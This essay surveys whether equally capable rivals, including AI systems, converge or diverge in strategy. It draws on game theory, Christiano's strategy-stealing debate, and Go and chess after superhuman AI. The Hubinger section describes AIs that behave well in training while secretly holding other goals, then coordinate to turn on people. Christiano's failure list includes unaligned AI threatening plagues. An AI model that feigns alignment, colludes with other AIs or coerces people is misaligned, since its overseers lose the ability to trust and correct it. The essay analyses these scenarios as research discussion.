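This example shows how much two firms can lose by following the same advice. Two equally capable firms must each enter one of two markets, worth 6 and 4. If both enter the same market, they split its value. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff.

| | B enters the larger | B enters the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| A enters the larger | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| A enters the smaller | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

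An adviser who considers only market size will tell both firms to enter the larger market, and each will get 3. But a firm that knows its rival will follow this advice can get 4 by entering the smaller one.

Now suppose that both firms use the same mixed strategy and enter the larger market with probability *p*. Against a rival who does this, a firm expects

- 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 3*p* from the larger market
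- 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from the smaller market

In equilibrium the two must be equal, since otherwise the firm would always choose the better one. This gives *p* = 0.8 and an expected payoff of 3.6 for each firm. The firms choose different markets with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32% of the time. They both enter the larger market 64% of the time and the smaller one 4% of the time.

If the firms could always arrange to enter different markets, they would earn an average of 5 each. When both follow the fixed advice, each loses an average of 2 of that, and randomising recovers only 0.6 of the loss. Firms that randomise also still choose the same market about two-thirds of the time, so a game that rewards different choices can often produce identical ones.

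The firms should choose different markets only if the smaller market is worth more than half as much as the larger. If the larger market were worth 9, half of it would be worth more than all of the smaller one, so each firm should enter the larger market whatever the other does.

That assumes the firms share a market peacefully. If a price war instead destroyed all the profit, a firm would earn nothing in any market its rival also entered. With markets worth 6 and 4, each firm would enter the larger one with probability 0.6, and they would choose different markets 48% of the time. Even with a market worth 9, both firms would no longer be certain to enter it. How fiercely rivals compete when they are alike therefore affects how often they choose to be different.

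### Play that never settles

A few lines of algebra are enough to solve a game in which each player has two choices. Real competitors have many more options and mostly learn from experience. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) asked whether such learning leads to an equilibrium in complicated games.

They generated two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player. They controlled how far the players' interests conflicted by setting the correlation between their payoffs. At −1 the game is zero-sum, and at 0 the two players' payoffs are independent. The payoffs stayed fixed while the players learned.

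Each player kept a running score for every move. In each period, the old score shrank by a fraction α, and the player added what the move would have earned against the opponent's current strategy:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + payoff

Each player chose a move with probability proportional to e raised to the power of β times the move's score. A small α means a long memory, and a large β means the player strongly favours moves with slightly higher scores. Experimental economists use such rules, called experience-weighted attraction, because they approximate how people learn in games.

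Players usually settled on stable strategies if they had short memories and the game was close to zero-sum, but not if they had long memories and unrelated payoffs. In some games their strategies moved in a cycle, and in others they were chaotic, meaning that they followed exact rules but were unpredictable in practice. A player might hardly ever use a move for a long time, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly favour it. Galla and Farmer conjectured that some games are impossible to learn from past data by any method, because the play is too irregular to forecast.

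Longer memories made play less stable, so more capable learners may be no more likely to settle into stable play. Galla and Farmer noted that people's learning in experiments seems to fall near or inside the chaotic range, but most of those experiments used games with few moves.

In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) found a simpler way to predict which games settle. In their method, two players take turns, each making the best reply to the other's last move. They either reach a pair of moves that neither wants to change or go round in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. With 10 possible moves each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7% of random games had no cycles. With 30 possible moves each and unrelated payoffs, 84% had at least one cycle, and 36% had no pair of moves where the players would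 settle.

Pangallo and colleagues then ran six learning rules on 1,000 random games with 20 moves, starting each game from 100 different positions. One rule repeated moves that had worked well, while another, called fictitious play, made the best reply to the opponent's average past behaviour. The most forward-looking rule predicted the opponent's next strategy and responded to that prediction. For all six, the share of cycles in a game accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in how often play failed to settle. Looking a step ahead did not ensure that play settled, because the opponent was also looking ahead.

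Galla and Farmer found that play settled most easily in games close to zero-sum, whereas Pangallo and colleagues found that more conflict made settling less likely. This is probably because the players in Pangallo's study reacted much more sharply to differences in payoff. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) found that chaos is even more likely with more than two players, and that players whose interests mostly agree do settle, but on one of many possible outcomes.

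Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge that real competition is not a random table of numbers. Coordination games, for example, have no best-reply cycles. They compare their work with the ecologist Robert May's finding that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, although many real ones have lasted a long time. Real markets might likewise have some feature that makes them settle, though cycles do occur among strategies for real board games. These studies also did not measure how much the players differed from each other. They show that strategies can keep changing indefinitely when nothing outside the game changes, which supports the Red Queen's half of the argument more than the case for variety.

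### Whether abler players would go straight to equilibrium

An obvious objection is that all these players are rather stupid. A sufficiently capable AI could calculate an equilibrium and play it from the start instead of finding one by trial and error.

This faces a mathematical obstacle. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof does not provide a fast way to find one. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that finding one is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. In *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, Goldberg (2011) describes PPAD problems as those where a particular combinatorial principle guarantees that a solution exists.

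You can picture the principle as a building full of one-way corridors, where every room has at most one entrance and one exit. You start in a room with an exit but no entrance. If you keep walking, you must reach a dead end, because the building is finite and you can never re-enter a room you have left. But the number of rooms can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so the walk could take longer than the age of the universe. A fast general method for finding equilibria would also quickly find the dead end in any such building. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, and if it doesn't, greater intelligence cannot supply it. Daskalakis and colleagues took their result as evidence that in some games, players would need a prohibitively long time to reach equilibrium.

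However, the result concerns the worst case. It implies that no method is likely to solve every game quickly, but most of the games that firms actually play might be easy, as the two-market game certainly is. Computers can also quickly solve any two-player zero-sum game if they can write out its full table of payoffs. The obstacle in chess is different, because that table would be impossibly large. And rivals may not need an exact equilibrium if they can get close enough that nobody has much to gain by changing. So we cannot rely on the difficulty of the mathematics to keep capable rivals from reaching equilibrium in an ordinary market.

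The objection weakens the case for variety less than it seems to, because rivals often differ in equilibrium. The sellers at opposite ends of the beach are in equilibrium, and so are two firms in different markets. If AI helped rivals find such equilibria sooner, it would make them more different.

Ability alone does not determine which firm should take which role. The two-market game has three equilibria: A takes the larger market, B takes it, or both randomise. Two firms with the same information and reasoning have no basis for choosing which of them gets the larger market. They can do better if both can see the result of the same coin toss, or if they already differ in some visible way. If A has a warehouse next to the smaller market, for instance, both advisers might use that fact to send A there and B to the larger one. The firms would then average 5 each instead of 3.6, although A would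 earn less than B.

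## Futures with several AI powers: arguments from 2004 to 2020

The ice-cream sellers and the people deciding whether to visit El Farol can change only their behavior. Writers on the long-term future of AI have considered competitors that can also copy themselves and edit their own minds. Competition would then select among kinds of mind as well as plans, and some of these writers expected few kinds to survive.

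### Minds that can be copied and edited

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that evolution could destroy most of what people value even if technology kept improving and no disaster occurred. He imagined uploads, people whose minds run as software. An upload that needs mathematics done could hire a specialised module instead of maintaining its own ability. If the modules are better and cheaper than anyone's own faculties, uploads that hire them will outcompete those that do all their own thinking. Eventually, standard modules trading with one another might replace all complete minds.

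Bostrom's other scenario concerns play, such as humour, music and art, which takes time that a competitor could spend working. He suggested that people enjoy it partly because spending time and resources on it shows off their health, talent or wealth. If an auditor could certify those qualities directly, anyone who still spent time on art would fall behind. Bostrom thought only a singleton could reliably stop this kind of evolution.

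He returned to both ideas in a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's guide to part of that chapter, summarises his view that artificial minds may become less distinct individuals as they outsource more of their thinking, and that they may not even be conscious if consciousness doesn't help them earn a living.

However, minds built from standard modules can differ. If a mind can use or leave out each of ten modules, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Bostrom's argument also requires that one combination beats the rest nearly everywhere.

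The argument also requires severe competition. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a guide to the opening of Bostrom's chapter, he expects this if new AIs draw their resources from a common pool. The kinds that copy themselves most would then become the most numerous, until resources ran short. A rule that each new AI must live on what its maker gives it could prevent this.

Moving into space would not relieve the pressure for long. One reader of the guide points out that the volume a population can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while the population can keep doubling. Between the first year and the fiftieth, a sphere whose radius grows steadily becomes 125,000 times as large, while a population that doubles every year becomes more than 500 trillion times as large.

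Another reader asked why, if art is mostly a display of wealth, men don't try to impress women with an audited financial statement instead. One answer was that the first man to do it would look weird, which is itself a bad signal. A convention can therefore keep a costly habit going, but only while dropping it puts people at a disadvantage.

The economist Robin Hanson described one such future in far more detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). An em is a software emulation of a particular person's brain. Because copies are cheap, employers would want copies of whoever does a job best, so Hanson expected most ems to be copies of a very small number of highly productive people. But he also expected ems to do many kinds of job, with copies of the same person learning different trades and running at different speeds to suit their work.

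Hanson was less gloomy than Bostrom about what competition would do to ems' lives. Commenting on *Superintelligence 18*, he wrote that ems might have to work long hours to survive but need never be hungry or ill, and could live in luxurious surroundings. Someone objected that ems who cared about their surroundings would lose out to ems who cared only about their jobs. But competition would remove a taste for luxury only if it made ems less productive, for example by distracting them.

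The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thought Hanson was far too optimistic. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he argued that fierce competition among minds that can edit themselves would strip away love, family, art and everything else that isn't maximally productive. Agents that put principle before profit would die out until only those that behaved optimally were left.

Yet Alexander expected agents to differ by environment. Empty space, asteroids, stars and inhabited planets would reward different activities, so different varieties of agent would live in each, and they might compete or cooperate. Alexander calls most of this speculation "total crackpottery", but biologists make the same point about niches. Agents perfectly adapted to different places will differ for as long as those places remain different.

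### Equal groups and equal shares

Other writers have asked how much each competitor would end up with. In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, Jessica Taylor considers games in which each player chooses an action and receives a share of the total. Shares can't be negative, and they add up to 1. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions they also swap shares, so nobody starts from a better position.

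Suppose 100 equally able groups play such a game and all use the same strategy, which may be a mixed one. By symmetry, they all have the same expected share. The shares add up to 100%, so each group's expected share is 1%.

If ten of the groups form an alliance and find a brilliant joint strategy, the other 90 can form nine alliances of ten, each using the same strategy and making its own random choices. All ten alliances are then identical, so each expects 10%. The first alliance can expect no more than its size would suggest, however good its strategy is, and the other 90 groups together expect 90%.

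If the first alliance has 30 groups, the other 70 can form two alliances of 30, with ten groups left over. The three alliances are identical, so none can expect more than a third of the total. The 70 groups can therefore expect at least two-thirds, slightly less than their 70% share of the groups.

A minority cannot protect itself in the same way, because it has too few members to copy what a majority does. Taylor proves this with a game in which each player picks an action, such as one of a million words, and those who pick the most popular one split the whole prize. If 51 of 100 players secretly agree on a random word, they will almost certainly take the whole prize, and the other 49 can only try to guess the word.

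In practice, Taylor's protection for majorities works only if they know the minority's strategy well enough to copy it. Whether a strategy works also depends on an actor's circumstances. For example, a landlocked country gains nothing from copying a rival's plan to build a port. Taylor suggests thinking of a strategy as a way to turn one's circumstances into resources, but says it isn't obvious how to recognise such a strategy from another actor's behaviour.

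### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applied Taylor's argument to a world where humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI, which has goals its developers did not intend, controls 1%. He assumed that for any strategy the AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent one. The humans must also gain flexible influence, such as money or computing power, because they don't yet know what they will eventually want. If the assumption holds, humans should keep about 99% of the influence.

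The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then make any opening move, follow the same strategy and win as well. They can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy. The first player needs only the same options as the second, and doesn't have to watch or copy anyone.

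For many strategies, the assumption is easy to accept. If an unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and put the money into a different bank account. Christiano also thinks total resources are nearly fixed over the very long run, because most of them are in distant parts of the universe. Colonising space a few decades sooner would add little, since stars and galaxies change over billions of years.

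Some strategies, such as doing business only with people who share one's values, work only for large groups. In a town of 99 Catholics and one Quaker, a Catholic who did this would still have 98 possible partners, while the Quaker would have none. Christiano therefore says that a majority can steal strategies from a minority but not the other way round.

He concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to true that we can act as if it were, and then consider where it might fail. He also noted that a majority of humans need not copy a dangerous minority, because they could stop that minority instead.

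Many readers were less convinced. In a poll attached to the post, 23 people estimated the probability that the assumption was a good enough approximation to act on. Their median estimate was 28%, and only four gave more than 50%. The respondents chose to answer a poll on a specialist forum, so the result shows that the assumption was controversial there but not whether it is right.

### Where equal ability is not enough

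Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considers AI alignment the most important, because if people can build powerful AI but can't control its goals, its abilities are of little use to them. Equally capable AI would avoid this problem if "capable" includes doing what the owner wants. But several of the other failures would remain, because they depend on what actors want and what losses they can tolerate.

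One of them is bargaining. Christiano imagines that 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% can't copy this strategy, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the total is 100, and let *r* be the chance that a threat ends in destruction instead of surrender. The minority has 1 and is demanding 50, so it gains on average if

50(1 − *r*) > 1

which is true whenever *r* is below 98%. If the majority threatens destruction to get the last 1 from the minority, it gains on average only if

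100(1 − *r*) > 99

and *r* must be below 1%. Both sides understand the threat equally well, but only the side with little to lose can afford to make it. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is, though he could imagine it being a big deal.

Similarly, a reckless actor that doesn't mind if the world ends can use profitable technologies that its rivals consider too dangerous. For example, a technology with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 50% chance of causing one within 70 years. A reckless state that used it could outgrow careful ones for decades, and they would be under pressure to adopt it too. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because he thinks extinction is much easier to cause on purpose than by accident. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote many of the comments on his post, replied that some people do want to end all life, perhaps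 to eliminate suffering. Christiano agreed that such people would have an advantage.

Actors with simple goals might also find it easier to cooperate. Two AIs that each want to maximise a known quantity can agree on a formula that combines the two, whereas people who don't yet know what they want have to design institutions and trust one another. If the unaligned AIs acted as one efficient coalition, the humans might fail to form 99 equally efficient coalitions.

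Christiano suggested that humans could hold a lottery. If 99 groups with one share each let a random winner control all 99 shares, each group still expects one share on average, but only one group makes the decisions. They could also divide what they produce together and decide later how to use it. Dai thought that coordination might be harder than this implies, especially across cosmic distances.

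Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Christiano's post, pointed out that small groups have less reason to pay for things that benefit everyone. Suppose a safety measure costs 0.5% of total wealth and prevents a loss of 1%. A united group that owns 99% of the wealth would avoid losing 0.99% of the total, so it should pay for the measure. A group that owns 1% would avoid losing only 0.01%, so it does better by letting others pay. If the majority is 99 separate groups that each own 1%, none of them has a reason to pay alone.

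If an AI is built to do what its owner wants, a rival can attack it by changing the owner's mind. Owners could protect themselves by avoiding nearly all conversation, but few would accept such a life. Some values may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano's example is a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, which might win converts more easily than a subtle view. People with the subtle view could use the same methods of persuasion and still convince fewer people.

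Human bodies are another weak point. An AI that doesn't need people can threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems they depend on. Humans could try to threaten the machines in return, since the complicated infrastructure that machines rely on may be just as vulnerable. As a last resort, Christiano thinks people could go into cold storage until it was safe to revive them, though he expects this will almost certainly never be necessary.

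Finally, people want things besides long-run influence. Suppose the unaligned AI invests all of its 1%, while humans invest a tenth of their 99% and spend the rest on living well. The AI then makes 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of all investment. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might take back by taxing savings. The advantage is one-time if humans then reinvest all the returns on their tenth, as the AI does. If they keep spending most of what they earn, the AI's share will grow every year.

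Taylor's theorem also requires a fixed total, but rivals can use up the thing they are competing for. Suppose two equal powers compete for territory worth 100, and each wins a share in proportion to its spending. If one spends *a* and the other spends *b*, the first power's net gain is

100*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*

This is greatest when 100*b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. The second power faces the same problem, so in equilibrium *a* = *b* = 25. Each gets half the territory, as it would have if neither had spent anything, but together they have spent half of what the territory is worth. Their strategies are identical, and both would be better off if they could agree not to compete.

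Most of these failures would keep strategies different at first, because some actors have options that others lack, such as threats and recklessness. If those options work, the actors that can't use them will later fall behind, and the survivors may be more alike than the original rivals were.

### Can an AI match strategies its owner does not understand?

Dai's main objection was that keeping control of an AI conflicts with competing successfully. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down. If it also defers to its owner's judgement about what to do next, it will inherit the owner's mistakes. Rivals whose AIs act freely would not have this handicap, even if all the AIs were equally capable.

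Christiano replied that the owner need not give detailed orders. He used "short-term preference" to mean something like telling the AI to make money and ensure that the owner keeps control of it, rather than telling it to start a car company. The AI could then choose the business. He also cared about what the owner would want after thinking carefully, not just what the owner happens to say.

Dai asked what would happen if the owner did not realise that some kind of resource was valuable. Christiano thought that if the owner expected rivals' resources to prove more useful, a good AI would recognise that the owner wanted those resources too.

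Dai responded with an example from chess. A person playing against a superhuman program may know that the program is getting a better position, but can't use that knowledge to play better. The only remedy is to let another program choose every move. That works in chess because the goal is simple enough to give to a program, but nobody knows how to write down everything that people want in the long run.

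Christiano's answer works if owners are willing to delegate most of their planning, but it leaves open how they could check that the plans serve them. It also implies that equally capable AIs may produce unequal results if some owners trust theirs more than others do. Owners who often overrule their AIs would make the competing strategies more varied, but they might get worse results.

Dai raised the possibility of cryptic strategies, which humans can't observe or understand and so can't copy. Christiano replied that an aligned AI wouldn't need to watch its rival, because it could find a similar strategy by the same method the rival used. On this argument, companies' strategies could become alike even if they were kept secret, because secrecy stops rivals from copying an idea but not from working it out themselves.

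Some actors may also find a strategy repugnant. Dai suggested that the best way for an AI to gain resources might involve creating software that suffers, a method humans would not want to copy. An unaligned AI might even choose such a method to prevent copying. Christiano was not sure that this was possible. Ordinary rivals face milder versions of the same problem, for instance when one company is willing to spy on its customers and another is not.

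### Equal influence without alike conduct

Even if the strategy-stealing assumption were exactly true, rivals could still choose different strategies, because the assumption only concerns which strategies are available to each of them.

Suppose 100 equal groups can each settle in one of two regions, one worth 60 and the other worth 40. The groups in a region divide its value equally. If 60 groups settle in the first region and 40 in the second, every group gets 1. A group that moved from the second region to the first would get 60/61, and one that moved the other way would get 40/41, so no group gains by moving.

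Every group in this example could do what any other group does, and all have equal influence, but 40 of them still live differently from the other 60. If they all settled in the larger region, each would get only 0.6. Copying keeps the shares equal, because groups would move if either region became more profitable, but they stop moving long before they are all in the same place.

Rivals can also behave alike without having equal influence. A power with ten times as many factories as its neighbour could run them the same way and remain ten times as strong. Taylor's and Christiano's arguments are therefore mainly about whether one actor can pull ahead, which is a separate question from whether rivals' strategies differ.

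### AIs that are built alike

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that advanced AIs would probably resemble one another because of how developers build them. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so a developer will use copies of one system for many jobs instead of training a new system for each. Other developers will copy whatever methods have worked. Hubinger thought many would do so even after those methods had led to safety problems.

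He was mainly interested in what this meant for alignment. If developers build their systems the same way, probably either nearly all the systems will be aligned or nearly none will. The first advanced system would then matter a great deal, because later systems would probably share its faults.

Hubinger also expected similar AIs to cooperate easily. This would make conflicts between them less likely, but also make it easier for them to turn on people together. Suppose 1,000 AIs behave well in training but secretly have other goals. If their goals differ, one of them might act too early because its developer could replace it or another AI could act first, and its failure would warn everyone. If they all have the same goals, they can wait until they are likely to succeed.

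One commenter objected that calling AIs alike means little without saying in what respect. He expected them to have the same learning algorithms but different fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for a particular job. Developers were already fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for different tasks. He thought an AI's alignment would depend heavily on fine-tuning. If AIs did turn out equally well aligned, he expected it to be because people had worked to make them safe.

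Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only until a system is general enough to do every job. After that, he argued, fine-tuning only determines which job it does, and he didn't expect that to change whether the system was aligned. They disagreed about how general training shapes a system's goals, and neither could settle that by argument alone.

The commenter also doubted that similar AIs would cooperate so easily, since people are built much alike and still fail to reach agreements. Even identical AIs can conflict if their goals refer to themselves or their owners. If two companies use copies of the same AI and tell each copy to make its owner the market leader, at most one copy can succeed. Hubinger accepted that AIs would probably have goals of this kind, at least when they worked for people who did. He thought bargaining between such AIs would be less dangerous than bargaining between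 aligned and unaligned AIs, which he did not expect to coexist.

The discussion also compared AI to fighter aircraft, where a small difference between very similar machines was enough to make rival pilots fight differently. In 1940, Britain's Spitfire and Germany's Messerschmitt Bf 109 were both single-seat monoplanes with one V12 engine and retractable wheels. But the Spitfire's engine, unlike the Messerschmitt's, tended to cut out if the pilot pushed the nose down sharply. German pilots could therefore escape by diving, and British pilots learned to roll upside down before following them.

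Rivals can copy AI more quickly than aircraft. An air force that captured an enemy fighter might need years to build a fleet of copies, but a developer with enough computers could start running a model stolen from a rival right away.

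## Games after superhuman AI, 2016 to 2026

Professional Go and chess players already face a small version of the situation that Christiano and Hubinger discussed. For years, they and their rivals have studied with the same programs, which are far stronger than any human. They can't consult these programs during a game, so they rely on what they have learned and can remember.

### Does better play leave less room for variety?

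A contest is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, and most popular games are a mixture of the two. In chess, a grandmaster beats a club player, who beats a beginner, but among three club players, A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A because of how their styles match up.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that such games are shaped like a spinning top. Its height represents skill, and its width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and widest at middling skill. It narrows again near the peak, because style matters less there and skill decides most games. If business and politics had this shape, better AI would push rivals toward the peak, where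 there are fewer strategies of similar strength.

The researchers measured the width with a method they call Nash clustering. Suppose there are five Go programs, A to E, each of which always plays the same way. A beats all the others. B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. E beats B but loses to the rest.

1. Two people each choose a program to play for them. In equilibrium both choose A, so A forms the top cluster by itself.
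2. Remove A and repeat. In equilibrium each person now picks B, C and D with probability one third each. Against this mix, E wins a third of its games and loses two thirds, so nobody should pick it. B, C and D form the second cluster.
3. E is the only program left, so it forms the last cluster.

The three clusters contain one, three and one programs, so they form a very small spinning top. The ranking applies to whole clusters, not to individual programs, since E beats B but is in a lower cluster.

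Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that the middle of the spinning top is very large in many games. In their proof, each strategy has a number, which it encodes in its early moves while decoding its opponent's number. Both strategies then look up the result in the same table, and the one listed as the loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins, draws and losses, so the game must contain strategies with that pattern. The number of strategies depends on how much information the players can exchange while either of them can still win.

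In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), each player can send 5.58 bits of information through their moves. Since 2^5.58 is between 47 and 48, the game contains every possible pattern of results among 47 strategies. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Each could fill 180 points on their own half of the board in any order, and the order can carry at least 1,000 bits. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first.

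The theorem proves only that mediocre strategies, which nobody who wanted to win would use, vary hugely. For evidence that variety shrinks as play improves, the researchers relied on tests of nine games: noughts and crosses, a version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex, two small versions each of Go and Quoridor, and the computer game StarCraft II.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" (2020) predicted that strategies vary most at middling skill and least near the top. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 strategies, so the researchers could only test samples. For each board game, they created about 1,000 programs that looked different distances ahead, including some that tried to lose. For StarCraft, they used 900 programs from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player. All nine games showed the predicted pattern, although the strongest strategies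 in 3-by-3 Go still needed some variety.

The sampling probably exaggerates the narrowing. Many of the programs moved at random whenever they couldn't search to the end of the game, which made the weaker ones differ from each other. A program that can search to the end makes no random moves, so copies of it play identically even with different random numbers. But the same shape also appeared in a game the researchers invented, which had only 161 strategies and could be examined without sampling.

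The hypothesis also covers only differences that affect who beats whom. Perfect players may still differ in other ways. In noughts and crosses, for example, they can start in a corner, in the centre or on an edge and never lose.

Variety also helped players improve. The researchers started with a group of weak strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled through strategies without making lasting progress, but large enough groups nearly always reached the best strategies. Rivals that became alike too early might therefore stop improving while still far from the best strategies.

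### From board games to business and politics

People keep playing games in which players improve with practice and several styles can win, and they abandon other games. Czarnecki and colleagues deliberately studied games of this kind. Markets and conflicts don't persist because people enjoy them, so there is less reason to expect them to have the same structure.

The researchers found a different shape in Blotto, a game that theorists study but few people play for fun. In one version, two players each divide 10 soldiers among five battlefields without seeing the other's choice, and whoever has more soldiers on a battlefield wins it. An even split of 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 loses to 3, 3, 3, 1, 0, which loses to 4, 4, 1, 1, 0, which loses to the even split. The clusters in Blotto grew as strategies got stronger, because a strong player has to mix more arrangements to stay unpredictable.

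A political party dividing money among constituencies or a company dividing advertising among cities faces a similar problem. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the order of play. In most popular games, players take turns and can respond to what they see, whereas Blotto players commit in advance. The spinning top model therefore describes contests with visible moves better than contests with secret plans.

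Business and politics also usually involve more than two actors, who can gain or lose together. The two firms choosing between markets, for example, both gained by entering different ones. Laws and technologies also change more often than the rules of Go. The result makes it plausible that ability reduces variety in some contests, but a given market may not be one of them.

### New moves in Go

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Developers released free superhuman programs from 2017, and professionals soon began training with them.

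*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all within the first 60 moves of a game. It used KataGo, a free superhuman program, to compare each player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

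They also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the data. This move tends to come later as records accumulate, because more sequences have already appeared, but after AlphaGo it started coming earlier.

The gap in quality between new moves and other moves also narrowed. Before AlphaGo, a move that departed from known sequences scored about 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves by the same player at the same stage. Afterwards, it scored only about 0.09 points lower.

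Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the program's moves. About 60% of the moves in their data differed from KataGo's first choice, and the quality of these moves rose too. So did the quality of moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have left known sequences by move 21. Players also improved at answering opponents who departed from the program's line. These results suggest that professionals learned something general. However, a competitive player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale (2025) reads the same data in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* as evidence that AI has had a minimal effect on human performance.

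Play can become more novel without becoming more strategically diverse. If every professional switched to the same new opening tomorrow, their games would be very similar to one another, even though they would be unlike any on record.

### Go openings before and after AlphaGo

In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), the anthropologist Bret Beheim measured diversity more directly, using 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024. Beheim focused on the first two moves, one by each player, because they strongly influence the rest of the game. There are 16,902 possible pairs after allowing for the board's symmetry, but players had used only 256, and the eight most popular made up 90% of games.

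He summarised this variety as an effective number of openings,

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of games that use each opening. If half of players use one opening and half use another, the effective number is 2. If 90% use one and 10% use the other, it is about 1.4. For the whole dataset it is 11.1.

Diversity reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory. It rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. Players had made far more radical experiments in the early 1930s, most of which disappeared after the Second World War.

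Beheim connects the long decline in diversity with how players learn from one another. Diversity peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now, divided into many small groups. Since then, the internet and international tournaments have merged those groups into a few large ones, where everyone can quickly settle on the same standard moves. A single respected player could also have this effect. In 1996, Go Seigen criticised a popular eighth move, and it vanished from professional games soon afterwards.

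This is a correlation, and two opening moves are a small part of a game that often lasts more than 200, though Beheim found a similar pattern of brief disruption in the third to fifth moves. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, concludes that anyone who blames AI for convergence must separate AI's effect from the effect of the networks through which people receive it. The same problem arises for businesses, which had the internet and shared consultants before they had chatbots.

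Other studies find that professionals came to play more like the programs. *PGD* (2022), which introduces a large dataset of professional games, reports that players matched AI's preferred moves much more often after 2016. The increase was large in the first 50 moves, where players could most easily reuse remembered answers, and much smaller later, when positions are harder to prepare for.

dig.watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who train every day by reproducing the moves that programs such as KataGo suggest. It reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, makes the same choice as AI more than 37% of the time. By itself this figure isn't evidence of much copying, since about 40% of the moves in Shin and colleagues' seven decades of data matched KataGo's, though the two counts may cover different stages of the game. Lee Sedol nevertheless thinks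 that something has been lost. "If you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he told MIT Technology Review, in a passage that smatovic (2026) and others discussed on the forum TalkChess.

### Harder positions

Players could also have become more alike in their general approach than in particular moves. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much different parts of the board depend on one another. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. To estimate the links, they placed an extra stone at random and used KataGo to predict which areas would change hands. They then calculated a number they call strategic tension, which is high when one move can affect several fights at once.

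Professional Go players have played games with more tension since 2016, which brings their play closer to that of neural-network programs. But tension had been rising since about 2008, when Go programs were improving but still much weaker than the top professionals. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled above its earlier level.

The study compares averages, so it suggests that professionals moved in the same direction, but it doesn't show whether they now differ less from one another. It also found that people make more mistakes as fights accumulate, while the strongest programs seem to keep their error rates low. If professionals have adopted a way of playing that none of them can fully handle, some may still play it much better than others.

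### More draws in chess

Stockfish, a free chess program, improved greatly in September 2020 when its developers added a neural network. It was already much stronger than any person, but players had sometimes doubted its judgement in slow, strategic positions.

The economists Ben-Moshe and Genesove studied 3.9 million slow tournament games in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). About 24% were draws before the Covid pandemic and about 28% afterwards. Draws also became about four percentage points more common when the same two players met again with the same colours, so a change in who was playing doesn't explain the increase. After the pandemic, two players rated 2000 drew about as often as two players rated 2144 had before it.

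Chess ratings hardly changed. They depend on results against other rated players, so if everyone improves by the same amount, nobody's rating rises. Ben-Moshe and Genesove also found that players' rankings changed no more than usual. This pattern resembles what Porter called competitive convergence among companies.

The weaker players seem to have improved most. A gap of 100 rating points after the pandemic corresponded to a gap of about 79 points before it. The favourite's average score fell slightly as a result, but by almost nothing among pairs who had met in both periods. The researchers had no data on who used Stockfish or how, and they can't rule out that the pandemic changed players' habits in some other way.

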